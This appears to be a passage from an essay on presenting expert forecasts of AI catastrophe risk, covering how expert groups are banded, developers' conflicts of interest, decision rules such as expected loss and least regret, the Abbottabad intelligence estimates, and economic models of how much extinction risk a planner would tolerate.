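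Separate bands can also hide a disagreement when the organisers group the experts along a different line. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* finds that the difference between its median and another expert survey's is tiny compared with the difference between its own Asian and North American respondents. Separate bands for the two surveys would have looked almost the same and hidden the large disagreement that bands by region would have shown.

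### Groups defined by opinion

Sorting people by their estimates always produces a gap between the groups. Splitting the AI experts in the 2022 tournament into a less worried half and a more worried half would give medians of about 0.6% and 18%. These two halves of a single profession would differ by a factor of about 32, four times the factor separating the experts from the superforecasters.

The same thing happens when the example panel is split by opinion. The five lowest estimates have a median of 0.2% and the five highest have a median of 15%, the same medians as the forecasters and experts. But the split removes the overlap between the groups, so their full ranges become 0.02–0.5% and 3–50%. A reader who didn't know how the groups were formed might think the panel had two separate camps, although the estimates on either side of the split, 0.5% and 3%, are closer together than many pairs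 within a camp.

The labels in the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants can mislead. Two of the 11 sceptics were domain experts, so the split between the camps did not match the split between superforecasters and experts. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic who objected to the label because they considered themselves concerned about the risk, despite giving it a far lower probability, and another who called the risk "far too high considering the stakes". Members of each camp also disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

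A better reason to group people by view is that they may reason differently. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, argues that large differences between experts can reveal schools of thought. It suggests that analysts may do best to keep such judgments separate and work out how each one affects the assessment. The 2023 camps did reason differently. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction.

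An organiser who wants to identify schools of thought could ask people which past cases they think AI resembles and group them by their answers before looking at their probabilities. The groups might then turn out to have similar estimates, which could never happen if the organiser had sorted people by their estimates.

### Who chooses the groups

The choice of which groups get separate bands can make a chance difference look like a real disagreement. An analyst might compare men with women, academics with company staff, and older people with younger ones. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the groups before collecting the estimates removes the temptation to report only the most dramatic split.

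The organiser must also choose where to place people who belong to more than one group. Suppose the example panel's least worried expert, whose estimate is 0.5%, also has a superforecaster's record, and the organiser moves her to the forecasters. The forecasters' median rises from 0.2% to 0.35% because her estimate is high for that group, and the experts' median rises from 15% to 17.5% because they have lost their lowest estimate. Both groups look more worried, although nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

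Murphy and colleagues assigned respondents by their current main employer, so a widely cited computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry staff. This rule could distort a band for developers. If the most worried employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in 2026, their estimates no longer count toward the band, so it could fall after a wave of resignations over safety.

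Group names can also suggest more unity than there is. The panel's policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, and of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. A single band labelled "policy experts" would combine them. Murphy and colleagues also found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. They deliberately defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, so a separate band for this group would partly reflect the views of people who study the danger. Reducing the group's weight to match its share of invitations did not meaningfully change the panel's overall forecasts, but those were mostly about AI's progress and use.

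### Whether developers should have a band

If an organiser puts developers in the domain experts' band, the band reflects the developers' knowledge of the newest models but hides their commercial interest. A separate band makes that interest visible, but readers still won't know how to correct for it, because it could push an estimate either way.

Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people to ask. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of how researchers consult experts, counts professional, institutional and intellectual interests as well as financial ones. A commenter on the Institute's summary of the 2023 project argues that AI safety researchers have such an interest, since their work would be among the most important in history if they were right. The commenter thinks superforecasters have little to lose by changing their minds. According to the review, many organisations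 require experts to declare their interests and may limit the role of those with substantial conflicts.

The 2025 Delphi study of 24 risks instead reported answers only in aggregate, which MIT Sloan describes as a way to limit the influence of individual interests. But this means readers can't check whether people at AI companies answered differently from everyone else.

A developers' band would also need a careful label. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents on the 2025 panel worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so an "industry" band would mostly reflect other employers. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. The organisers gave their answers extra weight to compensate, but weighting can't correct for any difference between the staff who responded and those who didn't.

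A reasonable compromise would be to print developers' estimates separately, list each person's employer and financial interests, and leave the estimates out of any combined figure. Readers could then use what developers know, while a company's staff could not shift the main result.

### Every expert side by side

An organiser can avoid most of these choices by showing each expert's own range. For a 1995 study, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists, asked each for a probability distribution of the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, and drew the distributions on the same scale without combining them. Most of the ranges overlapped, but one scientist expected hardly any warming and gave a very narrow range. A reader could see both the broad agreement and the confident dissenter, which a band for "climate scientists" would have hidden.

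Later studies followed the same approach. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists about three possible futures. All 14 named the effect of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Experts can agree on this even when their estimates differ, and their agreement would help a government decide which research to fund. An AI panel could ask its experts to name the largest source of their uncertainty about the risk of catastrophe.

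Showing each expert's answer separately also preserves views that only one or two people hold. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents show. Its participants complained that the questionnaire had no box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", only one for very low confidence. On an AI panel, such a box would keep people with no view from being recorded as believing the risk was 1% or 50%.

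For the example panel, the display would have ten lines, perhaps with one colour for forecasters and another for experts. The colours would show that experts tend to give higher estimates, and the individual lines would show where the two groups overlap. The organiser would still have to choose the panel and would need each member's own range, which surveys about AI catastrophe have generally not collected. Until they do, the display could show one dot for each person's estimate.

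A chart with a line for each expert is impractical for a survey of 1,489 researchers, but a histogram with narrow bins would still show more than a band. With a small panel, readers who know the field may be able to guess who gave which answer even if the organiser leaves out the names.

Ranges also assume that experts can express what they know as probabilities. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues identify this assumption in the standard methods. The answers remain judgments however carefully an organiser displays them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating expert interviews as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

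### Readers who choose the band they like

Separate bands for each group make selective quotation easier. Readers can quote just one end of the widest band, but group bands let someone who prefers a low or high figure attribute it to a group with a claim to authority.

There is some experimental evidence that people read uncertain figures in this way. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which readers' motives and worldviews affected which values in a numerical range they thought more likely. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for skill with numbers and reasoning ability, but it was weaker when they made the correct interpretation clear.

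These experiments tested ranges, so they are only indirect evidence about separate bands for named groups. Readers might be more biased when they can choose between groups, or less biased because two labelled bands leave them less to guess than one vague range. An experiment could test this by showing different readers the same ten estimates as a widest band, as group bands or as ten separate dots, and asking each reader how likely a catastrophe is.

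Choosing one group isn't always a sign of bias. *The Returns to Science* reports both groups' estimates and then favours the superforecasters, giving three reasons: people with lower estimates predicted others' forecasts better, those with high estimates showed signs of pessimism, and the limited evidence on track records leaned towards superforecasters. These reasons are open to dispute, and the third is weaker now that the tournament's 2025 scores have put the two groups about level.

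An organiser can't stop readers from quoting only one band, but can make a partial quotation easier to challenge. Beside each band, the report could print how many members of each group gave estimates within it. For the forecasters' 0.1–1% band, that would be two of the five forecasters and one of the five experts.

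## What a decision maker loses with each form of report

A minister has to make a decision using whichever band she receives. Suppose a safety measure, such as compulsory testing of new AI models, costs 2 and would prevent an AI catastrophe costing 100 in the same units. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, so the measure is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. On the example panel, five of the ten members put the risk above 2% and five put it below.

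### One probability

The standard rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. It requires a single probability, but the three simple ways of combining the panel's estimates lead to different choices.

| Combined figure | Probability | Expected loss from doing nothing | Cost of the measure | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
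| Mean | 9.3% | 9.3 | 2 | Act |
| Median | 1.75% | 1.75 | 2 | Do nothing |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.4 | 2 | Do nothing |

If the minister relies on the median when the mean is right, she does nothing, and her expected loss is 7.3 higher than if she had acted. If she relies on the mean when the median is right, she acts, and her expected loss is only 0.25 higher than if she had done nothing. If these are the only two candidates, she should act if she gives the mean more than about a 3% chance of being right.

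All three figures are in the consensus band of 1–10%, but the 2% threshold is too, so a minister who sees only the band can't tell whether to act. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, a study of intelligence analysis, argue that a range is equivalent to its midpoint if nothing shows which parts are likelier. The midpoint here is 5.5%, so she would act, although two of the three combined figures are below the threshold. The band would be enough to decide on a measure that cost less than 1, which would be worth buying at any probability in the band, or more than 10, which would not be worth buying at any.

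The calculation also needs the probability of catastrophe without the measure, which may not be what the forecasters gave. A comment on Hanania's essay points out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% risk because she sees an 80% chance that governments will adopt a measure that removes the danger. Her estimate for a world without the measure is then 5%, which is above the threshold and supports the measure, although her 1% forecast is below it.

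Some economists object to relying on a single probability. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He would rather report the range that the data and credible assumptions allow, then use a decision rule that doesn't require picking one theory.

### Only the ends of the range

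Two such rules use the widest band, 0.02–50%. Under the worst-case rule, the minister compares the worst expected loss from each option. If the highest estimate is right, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50, while the measure costs 2, so she acts. She would also act if the measure cost 49. The other nine estimates have no influence, so one panel member who wanted the measure could secure it by exaggerating.

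Friedman and Zeckhauser think caution should affect how a decision maker values outcomes, not the probabilities she uses. A minister who especially fears a catastrophe could value the loss at 200 instead of 100. The threshold would then fall to 1%, and the measure would be worthwhile on the median and the geometric mean of odds too. Anyone who disagreed could see that she had changed the value of the loss and not the forecast.

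The other rule is least regret. Regret is the loss from the option she chose minus the loss from the best available option, given the true probability. She picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if 0.02% is right | Regret if 50% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 48 | 48 |

She acts again, but this rule is less extreme than the worst-case rule. It favours any measure that costs less than about 25, as if the probability were 25%, the midpoint of the range. If the measure cost 30, the worst-case rule would still favour it, but least regret would favour doing nothing, which has a largest regret of 20, compared with 29.98 for acting. Both rules are more cautious than using the panel's mean, which would justify a cost of no more than 9.3.

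*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls least regret a reasonable choice when it is difficult to assign probabilities beforehand. The rule still depends on the two most extreme estimates, and adding an option that it rejects can change its answer. Suppose the decision maker is choosing between doing nothing and the measure that costs 30, and gains a third option, an emergency plan. The plan would cost 45 if the risk is low but 10 if it is high, because allies would then share the bill. The largest regret from doing nothing rises from 20 to 40, since the plan would have been much cheaper if the risk is high. The plan's own largest regret is 44.98, so the decision maker rejects it, but she now prefers the measure to doing nothing.

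The least-regret approach doesn't always give one answer either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that some choices between policies based on data have infinitely many least-regret rules when the uncertainty that more data can't remove is large enough.

### What it would be worth to settle the dispute

The forecasters' tenfold band, 0.1–1%, is below the 2% threshold, and the experts' band, 10–100%, is above it. The minister can therefore see that she should act if the experts are right but not if the forecasters are.

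Suppose she gives each group's median, 0.2% and 15%, an even chance of being the true probability. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 7.6, so if she has to decide now, she should buy the measure for 2. If she could first learn which group is right, she would pay 2 if the probability were 15% and accept an expected loss of 0.2 if it were 0.2%, an average of 1.1. Learning which group is right is therefore worth 0.9 to her, nearly half the price of the measure.

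A single pooled figure hides the value of settling the dispute. Ten people who all gave 7.6% would produce the same average as the two medians, but they would already agree. The two medians keep almost all of the information that matters here. If each of the ten individual estimates has a one-in-ten chance of being right, learning which one is right is worth 0.87.

The value depends on how much she trusts each group:

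| Chance that the experts are right | Best choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after learning who is right | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 12% | Either | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Act | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | Act | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

An answer is worth most when the two groups are far apart and the average probability is at the threshold, where she has no reason to prefer either option. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) derives a similar result for doctors who treat two kinds of patient according to their average risk. The largest possible regret occurs when the average is at the treatment threshold and the two kinds of patient have risks as far apart as that average allows.

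In this example, 0.9 is an upper limit on what research is worth. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate didn't settle the dispute, and answers to the most informative questions the participants found would change their estimates only a little. A study with a 10% chance of settling it would be worth about 0.09.

Waiting is also dangerous if the experts are right. If the minister can't act until the answer arrives, and more than about 12% of the risk falls within that period, waiting is worse on average than buying the measure immediately. She might avoid this choice by starting a measure whose cost is spread over many years, such as an inspection scheme, and ending it if the forecasters prove right.

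### The odds at Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, American intelligence suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama had to decide what to do using a range of estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount a March discussion in which the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people were at about 80%, and some were as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

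Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have settled on a higher figure. They compare his position to drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60%, and anyone who uses a lower figure is giving extra weight to the 40% urn. The four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. They would go higher still, because the lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" told to argue against the evidence. In an interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that choosing 50/50 implicitly gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

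The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes this account of Obama's reasoning. He cites Obama's later remark that his advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. In Kay's view, Obama said 50/50 to mean that he didn't know and had to decide anyway.

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving a president one combined probability and a separate statement of how far new evidence might move it, which they call its responsiveness. They describe three situations in which analysts start at 70%. The last column assumes the raid is worthwhile at a probability of 50% or more.

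| Situation | Possible estimates a month later | Chance that the raid would no longer be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have used up their sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0% |
| Small changes are likely | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 5% |
| Decisive evidence may arrive | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 15% |

The later estimates average 70% in each case, but waiting is useful only in the last two. Waiting was also risky in 2011, because bin Laden might have learned that Americans were watching the compound.

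A report on AI could use the same format, but choosing the single figure would be much harder. For the four Abbottabad estimates, the mean is 69%, the median is 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 75%, so it hardly matters which one a report uses. For the example panel, the highest of these three figures is nearly seven times the lowest.

Morell said that people differed because of their past experience, not because they had seen different intelligence, and his own caution came from the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The tournament's participants also disagreed after reading the same briefing.

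### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

Another comment on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction "prompt very similar policy responses", because people should try to make either risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

The claim holds for the minister's choice when a measure is cheap or very expensive. If the loss is 100, someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 17% would both buy a measure that costs 1 and refuse one that costs 30. They would disagree only about measures that cost between 2 and 17. The two camps of 2023, whose final medians were 0.12% and 20%, would disagree about measures that cost between 0.12 and 20. If the costs of possible measures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, the first pair would disagree about 23% of the measures and the camps about 56%.

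Less burdensome measures also need less justification. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is strongest when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. So a minister could introduce a small reporting requirement for AI companies without resolving the panel's disagreement, but would find it much harder to defend a ban on some models.

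When the choice is how much to spend, the gap can matter even if everyone favours spending something. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main scenario has a one-time risk of extinction within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With his figures, the best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, for an extinction risk *δ* satisfies approximately

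e^(6.93*s*) = 423 × *δ* × (1 − *s*)²

The left side is related to how quickly further spending becomes less effective, and the right side to how much the lives at risk are worth compared with the consumption people give up. Jones reports the result for a 1% risk, and the other results come from solving the equation.

| Extinction risk | Similar estimate | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
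| 0.12% | Sceptics, 2023 | 0% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 5% |
| 1% | Jones's main scenario | 15.8% |
| 2% | The comment's lower figure | 23% |
| 3% | AI experts, 2022 | 27% |
| 17% | The comment's higher figure | 45% |
| 20% | Concerned camp, 2023 | 46% |

The forecasts cover the period to 2100 and Jones's risk covers only about a decade, so the table illustrates the size of the gaps and isn't meant as a budget. The comment is right to the extent that the best spending at 17% is only about twice the best spending at 2%, and both are very large. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic.

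The claim fails for lower estimates, because spending isn't worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24%. That threshold depends on how well spending works, and would rise to about 1.6% if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk. The AI experts' figure would then still justify some spending, but the superforecasters' figure would not.

### A model of tolerable risk

Governments may also have to decide whether companies should build the most powerful AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first circulated in 2025) models a planner who wants the best for humanity and has two options. In one, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. In the other, AI takes over the main decisions in society, then either everyone dies at once or consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year. If extinction counts as zero welfare, the highest risk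 of extinction the planner accepts is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁, where *W*₀ is total welfare in the safe world and *W*₁ is total welfare if AI takes over and humanity survives.

The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a level of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, however rich people are. Above 1, the benefit has a ceiling, so no amount of growth can make up for a substantial risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner tried four levels of risk aversion, each with 20 combinations of growth and how much the planner discounts the future.

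| Risk aversion | Highest risk the planner accepts | Choice at 2% | Choice at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% or more | Build | Build |
| 1 | 5.5–91% | Build | Build in 17 of 20 combinations |
| 1.5 | 0.05–0.3% | Don't build | Don't build |
| 2 | About 0.0001–0.001% | Don't build | Don't build |

The first row leaves out five combinations for which the model can't compare the options. In 72 of the remaining 75, someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 17% make the same choice. In 32 of those 72, both would build the AI, which isn't the choice the comment implied. The tournament's gap between 0.38% and 3% doesn't change the choice in any combination, while the gap between the 2023 camps changes it in about a fifth.

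Differences in values have a much larger effect. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a 45% risk if risk aversion is 1 and only 0.28% if it is 1.5, a level that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. Two ministers with identical beliefs about AI could therefore make opposite choices. In slides from November 2025, Jones reports a similar contrast, where the acceptable risk is 33% if risk aversion is 1 and 2% or less if it is 2 or 3. But if AI also halved death rates from other causes, even a planner with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because each person would be trading one risk of death for another.

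The risk in Growiec and Prettner's model is conditional on an AI takeover, whereas most surveys ask for an overall probability. Someone who gives a 2% overall risk of extinction and a 10% chance of a takeover believes that a takeover would be 20% likely to end in extinction. The figure to use in the model can therefore be many times higher than the one in a risk report.

Their model also covers the case where nobody can stop AI development and the planner can only pay to make it safe. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. If both risks were 10%, the planner would give up about 94%.
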